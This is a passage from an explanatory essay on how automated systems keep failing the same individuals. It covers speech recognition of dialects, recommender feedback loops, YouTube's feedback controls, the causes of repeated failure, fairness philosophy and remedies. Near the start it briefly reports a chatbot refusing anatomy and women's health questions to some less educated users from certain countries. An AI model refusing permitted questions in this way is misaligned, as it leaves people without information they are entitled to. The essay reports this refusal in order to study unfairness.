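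Refusals could be much more concentrated on the same people if the 11% is an average of very different rates. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer questions on some subjects, including anatomy and women's health, for less educated users described as coming from Iran or Russia. A trainee nurse with that background might have been refused in most study sessions, while a neighbour who asked about cooking was never refused. Memory features could make this worse, because a chatbot that stores personal details can use them in every later conversation. A cue that a researcher typed once would then affect the same person each time.

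GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on humanities questions fell by 12 points when every question was rewritten with the full set of dialect features. This is a fair estimate of how the rewriting affects the average question. But real people use these features to varying degrees and often change their style for a machine, so the result doesn't show whether all dialect speakers lose a little accuracy or a few lose a great deal. Testing more artificial prompts won't show this either.

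### A panel that could identify the people affected

Some of the work needs no new recordings. Koenecke and colleagues published their data, with 29 excerpts per Black speaker and 51 per white speaker. If the files identify the speakers, that is enough for a first estimate of each person's error rate. Anyone with the audio and access to current recognisers could also rerun the excerpts and check whether the people with the worst transcripts in 2020 still have the worst ones.

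For language models, researchers would have to recruit people. A workable panel might have 400 members, half of them speakers of African American English and half other residents of the same towns. Each would make one spoken and one typed request a day for 60 days, for a total of 24,000 of each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, about 87% of the variance in people's error counts over 60 requests would reflect real differences between them. The worst-served 5% would be only 20 people, but that is enough for a rough average.

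A panel for measuring repeated failure must recruit people whether or not they have had trouble with voice technology before. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their use of voice technology. All 30 had already said that they encountered errors and blamed them on the way they spoke, and 77% reported frustration. Selecting participants this way was sensible for a study of how errors make people feel, but it rules out any estimate of how common repeated failure is. A panel also has to include people who have given up on voice assistants. Researchers should pay members whether or not their requests succeed, and count those who drop out.

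In the same diary study, 28 of the 30 participants said they changed how they spoke to get better results. A log of their requests would therefore show fewer failures than they would get when speaking naturally. Counting only the final result would also miss two failures when a person succeeds on the third try. The panel should record each person's first attempt separately from any rewording and repetition, and report failure rates for both.

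Half of the tasks should be the same for everyone, so that an analyst can tell whether errors are due to the person or the task. In the study of dysarthric speech, results for individual speakers could only be descriptive, partly because the speakers had not all read the same prompts. But having members read a sentence aloud would remove much of the dialect from spoken requests, and having them copy one would remove it from typed requests. Researchers can instead set a goal with a picture or a short scenario, such as finding out whether a pharmacy opens on Sunday, and let members use their own words. The other half of the tasks would be whatever members wanted to ask that day.

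On some days, members would also reword their own request as they might for an official. Researchers could compare the two versions to measure the effect of style within one person, without using a machine's imitation of the dialect. They could send every first message to several models, five times each and in a fresh session each time, to distinguish lasting failures from random variation. They could also run a parallel set with memory turned on and, for speech, any adaptation to the user's voice turned on, to see whether personal data helps or harms.

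People who know the dialect should mark the results without seeing who made the request or how that person's other requests turned out. For speech, they should write their own transcript before they see the machine's. Wormald and Harrington's team made its reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and even careful reviewers can miss a plausible mistake in a transcript they are correcting. For language models, markers would record separately whether the answer was right, whether the member could use the explanation, and whether the model refused.

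*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* uses a mixed model with effects for speakers and words. The model also allows the benefit of a change to the recogniser to vary between speakers. The panel analysis could adapt it by replacing words with tasks and adding a measure of how strongly each person's language shows the dialect. If adding this measure removed most of the differences between people, testing by dialect would be a good way to find those whom the system fails. If the differences remained, as they probably would among the thirteen British men, an audit by dialect would miss many of the worst-served people. Fitting the model to the first 30 days and checking its predictions on the last 30 would show whether the same people were still having trouble.

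## Recommender systems: when a wrong picture of a user sustains itself

A recommender system can create a lasting disadvantage by itself, without relying on a trait the person already had, such as a dialect or a face. Recommenders choose videos, songs, news or products for each user and learn from how people react to those choices. A mistake about someone's taste can therefore keep the system from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

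### How the loop works

A recommender uses a user's past behaviour to estimate how likely that user is to click on each kind of item. It shows the items with the highest estimates, records which ones the user clicks on, updates its estimates from those records and repeats the process. It collects no record for items it never shows, so it cannot detect when it has underrated something the user would like. Researchers call this distortion exposure bias.

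Suppose a video app offers celebrity news and documentaries. Ana, a new user, would click on 10% of the celebrity videos and 30% of the documentaries. The app estimates her click rate for each kind as (1 + clicks) / (20 + times shown), so both estimates start at 5%. It always shows the kind with the higher estimate. The first video happens to be about a celebrity, and Ana clicks on it by accident.

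| | Celebrity videos | Documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true click rate | 10% | 30% |
| App's estimate at the start | 5% | 5% |
| Estimate after the accidental click | 9.5% | 5% |
| Estimate after 200 videos | about 10% | 5% |

Ana now gets only celebrity videos. She clicks on a tenth of them, which keeps the app's estimate for them above its estimate for documentaries, which is still 5%. A long run of ignored videos could push the celebrity estimate below 5%, and the app would then show her documentaries, but this never happens for about 82% of users in Ana's position. Checking the app's predictions would not reveal the problem, because Ana clicks on 10% of what it shows her, as predicted.

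If 50 of the app's 1,000 users are stuck like this and the other 950 click on 30% of their videos, the average click rate is 29%, only one percentage point lower than if nobody were stuck. But the 1st percentile of individual click rates is 10%.

Most real recommenders show some variety and also learn from other users, which could correct the error about Ana if people with similar clicks tend to watch documentaries. But learning from everyone can also create a feedback loop. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) proves that if a recommender doesn't correct for exposure bias and keeps retraining on its own results, the items it already shows often take up a growing share of its recommendations, crowding out relevant items that it rarely shows. Clicks also depend on what else is on the screen. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended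 Options* (2025) explains that an item that usually appears beside popular alternatives can look worse than it is.

Much of the research on these loops relies on simulated users. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) explains that researchers outside the companies can't experiment on live platforms.

### What counts as an error?

Researchers can compare a speech recogniser's output with a correct transcript, but a recommendation has no right answer to compare it with. Ana might ignore a good video because she is tired, or click on a bad one out of curiosity. Researchers therefore use substitute measures, most of which would miss her problem.

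| Substitute | Method | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out behaviour | Hide part of a user's history and check whether the system ranks those items highly | A good score, because the hidden clicks are also on celebrity videos |
| Mismatch with history | Compare the mix of items in the user's history with the mix recommended | No mismatch, because both consist of celebrity videos |
| "Not interested" signals | Count the items the user rejects | A warning, if she finds the button and uses it |
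| Surveys | Ask whether the recommendations suit the user | A warning, if she knows the app could offer something better |

Most studies test recommenders on held-out user behaviour. A common score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. If relevance is yes or no, a relevant item in position i adds 1 / log₂(i + 1) to the total, or 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. Dividing this total by the total for a perfect ranking gives a score from 0 to 1.

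A recommender's average score can exclude people it serves badly. *PUID* (2026) measures how well a recommender ranks the items each user liked above the items that user disliked, then averages the results across users. This calculation requires both kinds of feedback from a user, so the average excludes anyone who disliked everything.

Miscalibration is a mismatch between a user's history and their recommendations. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) measures it by comparing genres, and also measures popularity lift, which compares the average popularity of recommended items with that of the items in users' histories. Both measures work best if the history comes from choices people made without the recommender, such as searches. Even then, someone who wants to discover something new might welcome a mismatch.

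Surveys and rejections are the only substitutes in the table that could reveal Ana's problem, but they depend on her noticing it and making the effort to respond. A study should therefore ask a random sample of users about their recommendations and link their answers to the logs.

### People with unusual tastes

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. This works poorly for "grey sheep", people whose tastes few others share. *Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) defines mainstream bias as the tendency to give better recommendations to people with mainstream tastes. Popularity bias is a related tendency to recommend popular items too often, but measuring it doesn't show how well a recommender serves each user.

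*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows how mainstream bias can arise in a mathematical model. Recommenders often summarise everyone's tastes with a few dimensions. If a minority's tastes have nothing in common with the majority's, leaving out the minority's dimensions adds little to the total error. The majority then get exactly what they want, while the minority get popular items they don't like.

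In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the bias in three public data sets. They trained a widely used recommender on 70% of each data set and tested it on a held-out 20%. They scored how mainstream each user was by comparing their items with everyone else's, then sorted the users into fifths by this score. The table gives the average NDCG for the top 20 recommendations.

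| Data set | Least mainstream fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Most mainstream fifth | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.235 | 0.276 | 0.299 | 0.365 | 0.455 | 0.326 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.136 | 0.088 |
| Amazon (CDs and vinyl) | 0.110 | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.146 | 0.160 | 0.137 |

In the MovieLens data, the most mainstream users scored almost twice as high as the least mainstream. The ratio is similar in the Yelp data, but the bottom three fifths of users scored about the same, so the average hides a well-served minority more than a neglected one.

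Unusual taste may not explain the whole gap. The similarity measure divides the number of items two people share by the number either has used, so someone with a short history can't score high. The least mainstream fifth therefore probably includes many people who gave the system little information. Comparing people with histories of similar length would separate the two explanations.

The model also causes part of the problem. Pan and colleagues found that recommendations for the most mainstream users were best after about 60 rounds of training, while those for the least mainstream users kept improving for nearly 300. A developer who stops training when the average is best may therefore stop too early for some users. A method designed to correct this and other causes raised the score for the least mainstream MovieLens users to 0.275, but it also raised the score for the most mainstream users,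 to 0.473. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that some people are harder to predict even with a model designed for them.

A recommender that suits most people may be the wrong one for a particular user. Decker and Beel (2025), in *Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems via Meta-Learning on Algorithm Characteristics*, ran nine recommenders on six data sets and scored the top ten recommendations for each user. The best single recommender for each data set gave an average NDCG of 0.131, while picking the best one for each user after seeing the results would have given 0.282.

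That comparison overstates what individual users could gain. Each user's score depends on a few held-out items, so the best of nine scores is partly luck. When Decker and Beel trained a model to predict the best recommender for users outside its training data, the average rose only to 0.147, and on two of the data sets the model did worse than the single best recommender. One could measure how much of the difference lasts by choosing each user's best recommender in one month and testing it in the next.

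Newer technology does not necessarily remove the bias. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) examined recommendations based on language models' descriptions of people's musical taste. People who preferred popular tracks still got higher scores.

A separate recommender for niche tastes might help. In simulations, *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) found that adding one improved the average result for niche users in 35 of 36 scenarios, by up to 192%. But researchers choose the tastes and behaviour of simulated users, so these figures can't measure the size of the problem on a real platform.

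Studies of individuals remain rare. *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System* (Baidya, Patra and Dash, 2026) looks for under-served users by checking how well a model ranks items each person has already used, and whether the person's history is short. The first check would miss Ana, because the model ranks her past clicks very well. The second would find her only while her history was still short.

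### Do YouTube's controls correct the picture?

YouTube lets users reject a recommendation, which should break the loop by supplying the missing evidence. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested this for the Mozilla Foundation with a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, the button either sent YouTube one of four standard signals, such as "Not interested", or did nothing. The placebo group, whose button did nothing, showed what YouTube would have recommended without the feedback.

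Mozilla's analysis covered 22,722 people over nearly seven months, but only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, about five each on average. Research assistants judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos, and Mozilla used a model trained on their judgments to extend the analysis to 163 million pairs of rejected and recommended videos. The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of the unwanted recommendations. One participant rejected a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough, and Mozilla found similar videos in that person's recommendations three months later.

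*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used 139 automated accounts and reported very different results. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then repeated one kind of feedback up to 40 times. The table compares the two studies, with Liu and colleagues' results averaged over the four topics.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Topic's share of the homepage, before and after (Liu and colleagues) |
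|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 34.5% → 18% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 26.5% → 7% |
| Dislike a watched video | 12% | 26.5% → 14.5% |
| Not interested | 11% | 28.5% → 3.5% |
| No feedback | Comparison group | 26% → 34% |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's study and the most effective in Liu and colleagues' study. Their automated accounts pressed it whenever the topic appeared on the homepage, and did not watch videos on the topic again. Mozilla's volunteers rejected a few videos each and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside the video being watched, where Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any control. The buttons therefore seem able to clear a topic from the homepage if someone keeps using them, but do much less in ordinary use.

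In Liu and colleagues' survey of American adults, about 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button. According to 9to5Google, YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The controls may therefore be working as intended when a similar video appears later, though the user may still see it as an error.

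Neither study shows how failures were distributed across individuals. Mozilla pooled all pairs of videos, so people who received many recommendations counted most. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that calculating the rates by participant made no meaningful difference to the findings. Those rates are still averages, but the extension gave every installation its own identifier, so the data could show this distribution.

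### When badly served users leave

If Ana and the other 49 stuck users gave up on the app, its average click rate would rise from 29% to 30% without any improvement in its recommendations. This survivorship bias also affects research data. Baidya and colleagues kept only users and products with at least ten ratings, which cut one Amazon data set from 1,210,271 users to 1,340. The original users averaged fewer than two ratings each, and such data can't show how many of them left because the site served them badly.

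Departures can also make the recommendations worse for those who stay. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a system that a company repeatedly retrains on its remaining users. The number of users in a group changes as

next round's users = current users × share who stay + new users

A smaller share of a group's users stay as the group's error rate rises. A group with more errors therefore shrinks relative to the others, supplies less of the training data, and may get even more errors from the next model.

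Even a fair system can become unfair this way. In one example, a model must choose a single number for two equally large groups, whose ideal numbers are −1 and 1. It starts at 0, which is equally far from both. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the average moves towards that group's ideal, the model's error for that group falls, and more of its members stay. With the retention rule in this example, a small lead grows by about 10% per round.

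Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups that each gained 1,000 new users per round and lost users in proportion to the error rate. The model initially served both groups well, but in most runs its accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Their formula also shows how misleading an average over remaining users can be. If the share of users who leave each round equals the error rate, a group's size settles at the number of new users per round divided by its error rate. If two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round, one with a 2% error rate settles at 50,000 people and one with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. The average error rate over all current users is then 3.8%, although half of all newcomers face a rate of 50%.

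The evidence that real people would behave like this is limited. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in either African American or standard American English with an autocomplete system. The workers then said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers used their answers to simulate departures. In the simulation, about 70% of the minority group stayed each round with ordinary training, compared with 85% under a method that gives more weight to the largest errors. But nobody actually left, and the workers were copying other people's tweets rather than writing in their own dialect. People may also keep using a poor recommender because their friends use the same platform.

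To detect survivorship bias, a company can follow everyone who joined in a given month and compare the departure rate of people who got good early recommendations with that of people who got bad ones. It should report how many people left alongside the average accuracy for those who stayed.

### Choice or lock-in?

A feed full of one topic may correctly reflect what the user keeps choosing. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, watching 40 videos raised a topic's share of the homepage from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%, so users' own behaviour strongly affects what YouTube shows them. When accounts switched to neutral news videos, the topic's average share fell from 26% to 16% without anyone pressing a button. Mozilla acknowledges that what its volunteers watched after rejecting a video may have justified some of the similar recommendations.

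The same experiment also showed signs of lock-in. Accounts that only refreshed the homepage, without watching anything, kept getting recommendations on the topic. After accounts watched left-wing political videos, 26% of their homepage recommendations were for left-wing channels they had never watched, compared with 2% for channels they had watched. It is unknown whether a real person would have welcomed these recommendations, because automated accounts have no tastes.

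Ordinary logs can't settle the question because they record reactions only to items the system selected. *DPR* (2023) used data sets that combine ordinary feedback with fuller records of people's preferences, and found clearly different patterns in the two. For an individual, the most direct test is to show some items at random. Someone who would click on 30% of documentaries has a 76% chance of clicking on at least five out of 20 chosen at random, compared with a 4% chance for someone who would click on 10%.

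Researchers can use automated accounts to measure how quickly a system recovers from a mistake. They could give 100 accounts the same programmed tastes, make half of them click on one video that doesn't match those tastes at the start, and then let all of them follow their tastes. If the system corrects itself, the two groups' feeds will become alike, and the time this takes measures the lock-in.

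A platform could run a similar test on people by giving a random half of volunteers a fresh profile. If their recommendations returned to the old mix, that mix probably reflected their own choices. If the recommendations settled into a different mix, and these volunteers rated it higher than those with old profiles rated theirs, the old profiles had probably been keeping them from recommendations they would have preferred.

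## Find the cause and judge whether the concentration can be defended

A traveller with a wrong entry in a file and a speaker with an unfamiliar accent may have the same individual error rate, but they need different remedies. The cause also affects whether an operator can defend the failures, because leaving a known mistake in a file is harder to excuse than failing at a task that nobody can do.

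### Five causes and how to check them

The table lists possible causes in order, from the stored data about a person, through the input and the model, to the decision rule and the task itself. Finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. The checks are worth running only on people whose error rates have stayed high in new data, because some high error counts are due to chance.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
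|---|---|---|
| A wrong stored record | Correct the record or collect it again, then rerun the same occasions | The failures stop |
| A fixed trait that the system handles badly | Change that one feature and keep the rest of the input the same | The failures stop, and they begin for other people given the same feature |
| Too little similar training data | Retrain with more examples from similar people | Errors fall by more than with the same number of random examples |
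| A threshold set for other people | Move the threshold slightly | Many of the person's errors disappear at little cost to others |
| A task that is hard for anyone | Have people judge the same cases | They fail too |

A stored record can turn one piece of bad luck into many rejections. Pymetrics, the vendor in Bommasani and colleagues' hiring study, reused applicants' game results. Suppose ten employers use the same model, and there is a 40% chance that any one session of a qualified applicant's play leads to rejection. The chance that all ten reject the applicant is 40% if they reuse one session, but about 1 in 10,000 if the applicant plays again for each job.

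To check for this, the vendor could invite applicants with many rejections to play again and run the same models on the old and new results. The models always give the same score for the same data, so any difference must come from the new session. Some improvement is likely anyway, because applicants have practiced and because those chosen for bad results tend to do better next time, so applicants with good results should play again too. If the two groups then score about equally well, the stored results were mostly noise.

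To test whether a fixed trait causes the errors, an engineer could take a recording of Matthew, the fast talker whom CrisperWhisper transcribed least accurately, and slow it down without changing its pitch. If the errors disappear, speed was a cause. If they remain, speed may still matter, because fast speech and loose articulation may each be enough to cause them. In that case, an engineer who corrected only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. The engineer should therefore also change both together, and speed up a recording of someone whom the system normally transcribes well. The edited recordings have to stay realistic, or the editing itself may cause errors.

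Unusual traits are often scarce in training data, so a system may handle an accent badly because it was trained on few examples of it. A developer can test this by retraining the system twice, once with 50 more hours of speech from people with that accent and once with 50 more hours from the general population. If the first version improves more on that accent, this suggests a shortage of data. If neither version improves, the model may be too simple, or the recordings may lack the information it needs. Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial system, so they depend on the developer to run this test.

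Thresholds can make near misses look like clear failures. The pymetrics models gave each application a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. An applicant who scored 0.48 for ten positions and one who scored 0.10 for all ten would have the same record of ten rejections. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would reverse every decision about the first applicant and none about the second. But a low enough threshold accepts everyone, so ending someone's rejections this way proves little by itself. The analyst also has to count how many unsuitable applicants the new threshold accepts for each wrongful rejection it prevents.

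### "These cases are simply hard"

Toups and colleagues' tests suggest that difficult cases are only part of the explanation for these failures, though an operator may cite them to argue that any system would fail the same people. Ten people had labelled each picture in one set of faces, and the more they disagreed about a picture, the more often all three commercial services got it wrong. But the researchers had no trouble labelling a random sample of the shared failures themselves.

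How much the difficulty of the pictures seems to explain depends on whether one takes the difference between observed and expected shared failures or their ratio. The difference was largest for the pictures that people disagreed about most, but the ratio was largest where people agreed. An operator could cite the difference as evidence that ambiguous pictures are the main problem, and a critic could cite the ratio to dispute this.

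The human judgments in that test also weren't independent of the answer key, because the majority vote of the same ten people determined the correct emotion. The skin images are a better test here because a biopsy had settled each diagnosis. Two dermatologists both misclassified 155 of the 656 images. On those images, the two medical models were both wrong more often than if their errors were independent, but they were also both right more often, so these images were not uniformly hard for them.

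A shared flaw can also be mistaken for difficulty, as Jo and colleagues showed with OpenAI's models. The same thing happened with models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When the researchers estimated how hard each person was to classify using only random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, the forests' errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared once they added other types of model to the estimate, including artificial ones with independent errors.

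Calling a task "hard" is therefore an incomplete explanation unless we specify who finds it hard and what information they have. Suppose a speech recogniser keeps mistranscribing a man from Bradford. If listeners from Bradford can transcribe his recordings and listeners from elsewhere can't, the difficulty is unfamiliarity with the accent, and more training data may help. If nobody can transcribe a short clip but everyone can follow the whole conversation, the recogniser lacks context. If even people who know him can't follow a clear recording of the whole conversation, the operator has good evidence that the task is hard for anyone.

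### When an arbitrary rule spreads

Finding the cause doesn't settle whether the failures are morally wrong. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom Hedden and Raghavan count among the leading critics of shared algorithms, argue that a single employer's use of an arbitrary rule usually wrongs nobody. They call a rule arbitrary if it serves the employer's own aims badly. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces will miss good staff, but employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Using such a rule can still be wrong for another reason, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about the criteria.

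Creel and Hellman think this changes when the same rule governs many decisions. In one of their examples, a model's training data includes only a few graduates of one college, and all of them happen to be bad employees, so the model learns to reject everyone who went there. If one firm uses the model, those graduates can apply elsewhere. If most firms use it, they lose access to a whole line of work. A loss that large needs a justification, and an accident of the training data isn't one. Even a rule's accuracy may not be enough to justify the loss, because it mainly benefits employers. How serious the wrong is depends on how many opportunities the rule closes and how much they matter, so the argument is stronger for jobs and loans than for film recommendations.

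A weak point is that no single employer shuts anyone out of the sector. Each rejects the applicant once and, as Toups and colleagues note, may not know what the others decided. So it is unclear who has done wrong, even if the result is bad. This difficulty doesn't arise when one border agency or one platform keeps failing the same person.

### Equal standing and the burden on each person

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues appeal to relational equality, the view that members of a just society deal with one another as equals. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people need, among other things, access to education and a free choice of occupation to take part in the economy as equals. People rejected by every college or employer lack these, and may end up at the bottom of a social hierarchy. On this account, a person is harmed by being refused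 every job but not by being refused one. Bommasani and colleagues add that losing most opportunities may sometimes be enough to cause this harm.

*Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes the rival view that Anderson attacks, that justice should remove the effects of unchosen bad luck as far as possible. The two views can disagree about repeated errors. If a music app never learns someone's taste, a luck egalitarian has some reason to object, because the person didn't choose this bad luck, but the app doesn't lower that person's standing among others. A border check that repeatedly treats an innocent traveller as a possible terrorist is objectionable on both views.

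A different objection is based on comparing people's burdens one by one instead of adding them up. Steuwer, in *One by one moral theory*, argues that respecting people as separate individuals requires considering each person's point of view separately, and is sceptical of summing over people. On this view, someone who suffers 100 failures under one system has a stronger complaint than anyone who suffers two under another, even if both systems make equally many errors. Hedden and Raghavan report a version of this argument from Creel, who draws on contractualism, a theory on which arrangements are judged by whether people could reasonably reject them. On this argument, people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion and not just move it to other people.

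The philosopher Larry Temkin discusses a stronger principle, Disperse Additional Burdens, which implies that a large total burden spread thinly over very many people is generally better than a smaller total that falls heavily on a few. Temkin argues that following this principle case by case can make things worse overall, because small burdens accumulate. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* describes his example of a rescuer who can save a drowning child from severe brain damage, a burden of 10,000 units, by diving into a reservoir without first removing a watch. The watch battery pollutes the water slightly, which puts a burden of one unit on each of the million people who drink it. A single rescue seems clearly worthwhile. But if 30,000 rescuers do the same for 30,000 children, each of the million people bears 30,000 units, three times what each child would have suffered.

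If hundreds of services each spread their errors thinly over the public, each could defend its own small share while the combined burden on everyone grew large. A fair comparison therefore has to include the errors each person experiences across all the services they use.

*Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* rejects the principle itself, partly because it can conflict with impartiality, the idea that it makes no difference who in particular is at which level of well-being. Suppose ten people have levels from 1 to 10, and a change lowers the best-off person from 10 to 2 and raises everyone else by 2. Temkin's principle counts against the change because one person loses a lot and the others each gain only a little. Yet after the change, the worst-off person is at 2 instead of 1, the next at 3 instead of 2, and so on up to the top. An analyst who wants to protect the worst-served people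 should likewise look at each person's total errors after a change, not only at who bears the largest increase.

### What concentration has in its favour

Concentrated errors are easier to find and compensate for. Once the operator of the concentrated system has identified the 20 people it always fails, the operator could prevent every error by opening a staffed gate for them. The operator of the even system cannot predict whom it will fail next. Hedden and Raghavan similarly point out that discrimination may be easier to detect when all outcomes depend on one algorithm. These advantages require someone to look for such patterns, and the US agencies that screen travellers could not have done so because they did not collect the data needed to count repeated stops.

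Spreading errors also exposes more people to them. Over 100 occasions, about 870 of the even system's 1,000 users meet at least one error, compared with 20 in the concentrated system. If the total number of errors stays the same, spreading them evenly helps those 20 people but causes errors for about 850 others who would have had none. These newly affected users may object to the method as well as the result, since *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that people strongly dislike randomness in automated decisions.

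In hiring, a shared algorithm may not change the total harm, because it need not alter the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan also answer the complaint that it leaves some applicants with no chance. The philosopher John Broome thinks people should get chances in proportion to their claims, but Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the best-qualified applicants may have the strongest claim to the job. Even if Broome is right, all-or-nothing chances can be closer to proportional than equal chances are. If two applicants should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than 50% each.

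That reply works only if the ranking is correct. An algorithm that ranks the better applicant last gives that applicant a 0% chance and the other 100%, which is much further from the ideal than a coin toss. The defence is therefore weakest for repeated errors. It is stronger when the repeated rejections are correct, since no hospital should hire an unqualified surgeon, however many others have already refused.

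Using several algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people lose out each time. In one of Hedden and Raghavan's examples, one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so B gets no job. If both rankings reverse the next year, B still gets no job. Agreement between rankings can also have benefits. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds in a mathematical model that agreement makes the overall outcome more efficient, although inequality can grow if the rankings agree more about one group than another.

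### Does the fifth failure hurt more than the first?

If errors are judged by the total harm they do, whether concentrated errors are worse than scattered ones depends on how harm changes with repetition. If a first failure does one unit of harm, one failure each for five people does five units in total. Five failures for one person are worse only if the four later failures average more than one unit each.

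| Harm of each further failure | Five failures for one person | One failure each for five people |
|---|---|---|
| Rises (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | 15 | 5 |
| Stays the same (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Falls (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕) | 2.3 | 5 |

If each further failure harms a person more than the last, spreading the errors is better even if it turns the five failures into as many as 14 scattered ones. If each further failure does less harm, spreading is worse unless it cuts the total from five to two. Someone who compares burdens person by person would favour spreading in all three rows, because the person with five failures always bears more than anyone with one.

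Both curves are plausible. The fifth rejection hurts more than the first if an applicant's savings are running out. It may hurt less at an airport gate, where a traveller who expects trouble can arrive early and go straight to the staffed desk. *Aggregation within lives* (Temkin, 2009) suggests that burdens may not simply add up even within one person's life, so a single total for each person is a simplification. Researchers could estimate the curve by asking people after every failure how much time and money they lost and what they gave up because of it. They would need to follow people who stop using the system, since their last failure may have done the most harm.

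Harm can also jump once and then level off. Suppose the only harm is that a person's fifth failure in 100 occasions permanently locks their account. About 51 of the even system's 1,000 users would lose their accounts, compared with 20 in the concentrated system, so concentration does less harm even though the fifth failure is far worse than the first. If the lock came at the tenth failure, practically nobody in the even system would lose their account, but the same 20 people in the concentrated system still would. An analyst therefore needs to know which failure causes the jump, as well as whether later failures are worse than the first.

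### Which failures an operator can defend

The answer to Creel's question about a feasible, cheap alternative depends on the cause. An operator that knows a record is wrong can correct it, so it has no good reason to let the failures continue. An operator can defend a threshold if moving it would cause more harm to other people than it would prevent. A shortage of training data is a reasonable excuse for a new system, but the excuse weakens each year that the operator knows who is missing from the data and doesn't collect more.

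If competent people with all the available information also get a case wrong, the operator can defend the error, but its consequences need a separate defence. For example, even if no scanner can read a labourer's worn fingerprints, that does not justify denying the labourer subsidised food.

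## Reduce the concentration and check that it fell

Operators can try several ways to stop errors from falling on the same people. These remedies differ in whom they disadvantage, and some help the worst-served people by making results worse for everyone else.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Personal exception | The decision rule for one person | Security, if the exception lets an impostor through |
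| Second decision | Who or what decides after repeated failure | Staff time, and the person's own time if they must appeal |
| Adaptation | The model, for one person | Privacy, and accuracy for people with little data |
| Training for the worst-served | What the shared model learns | Accuracy for everyone else |
| Random choice in close cases | Who gets a scarce good | Some accuracy, and public acceptance |

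### Exceptions for known mistakes

Override records and the Cleared List are personal exceptions, which stop a known mistake from recurring without changing anyone else's results. If an exception is too generous, the system can miss a true match or admit an impostor.

In the earlier passport-gate example, lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 cut one traveller's failure rate from 16% to about 2%. An operator could lower the threshold for that traveller's passport alone. But if impostors' scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, a thief's chance of getting through with this passport would rise from 0.13% to 2.3%. If the operator made exceptions for 10 of 1,000 passports, the average chance over all passports would rise only to 0.16%, compared with 2.3% if the threshold were lowered for everyone. A thief who knew which passports had exceptions would steal those, so the operator should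 keep the list secret or ask these travellers for a second proof of identity.

### A second decision after repeated failure

An exception works only if someone knows what went wrong. Otherwise, the operator can send people with many failures to a member of staff or a differently built system. In the earlier log of 1,000 people with 20 occasions each, 40 people had five or more errors. If nothing changes, those 40 can expect about 193 errors over their next 20 occasions, out of about 1,000 for everyone. Reviewing their occasions, which are 4% of the total, would therefore reach about 19% of the errors. A second system costs less than staff but may fail the same people. On the DIGIT recordings, both rival services failed on 59% of the recordings that the best service got wrong.

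*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) asked 358 American adults what to do when two equally good models disagree about a case. Participants chose between pairs of methods, picking a human decision in 79.5% of the pairs that included it and a random choice in 27.9%. Extra costs usually made a method less popular, but made no significant difference for tumour detection, job probation or access to a care plan. The study suggests saving staff time by letting a more complex model settle most disagreements and leaving the rest to people.

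A review of repeated errors should start automatically, based on the number of errors made about that person. Disagreement between models is a poor trigger, because the models may agree about someone and all be wrong. Requiring people to appeal creates more work for those the system has already failed, and misses anyone who has given up.

An operator could also combine several systems into one, called an ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an ensemble can be at least as accurate as the separate systems, although they doubt employers could build one in practice. But once every available system is in the ensemble, none is left to give an independent second decision.

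### Adapting the model to one person

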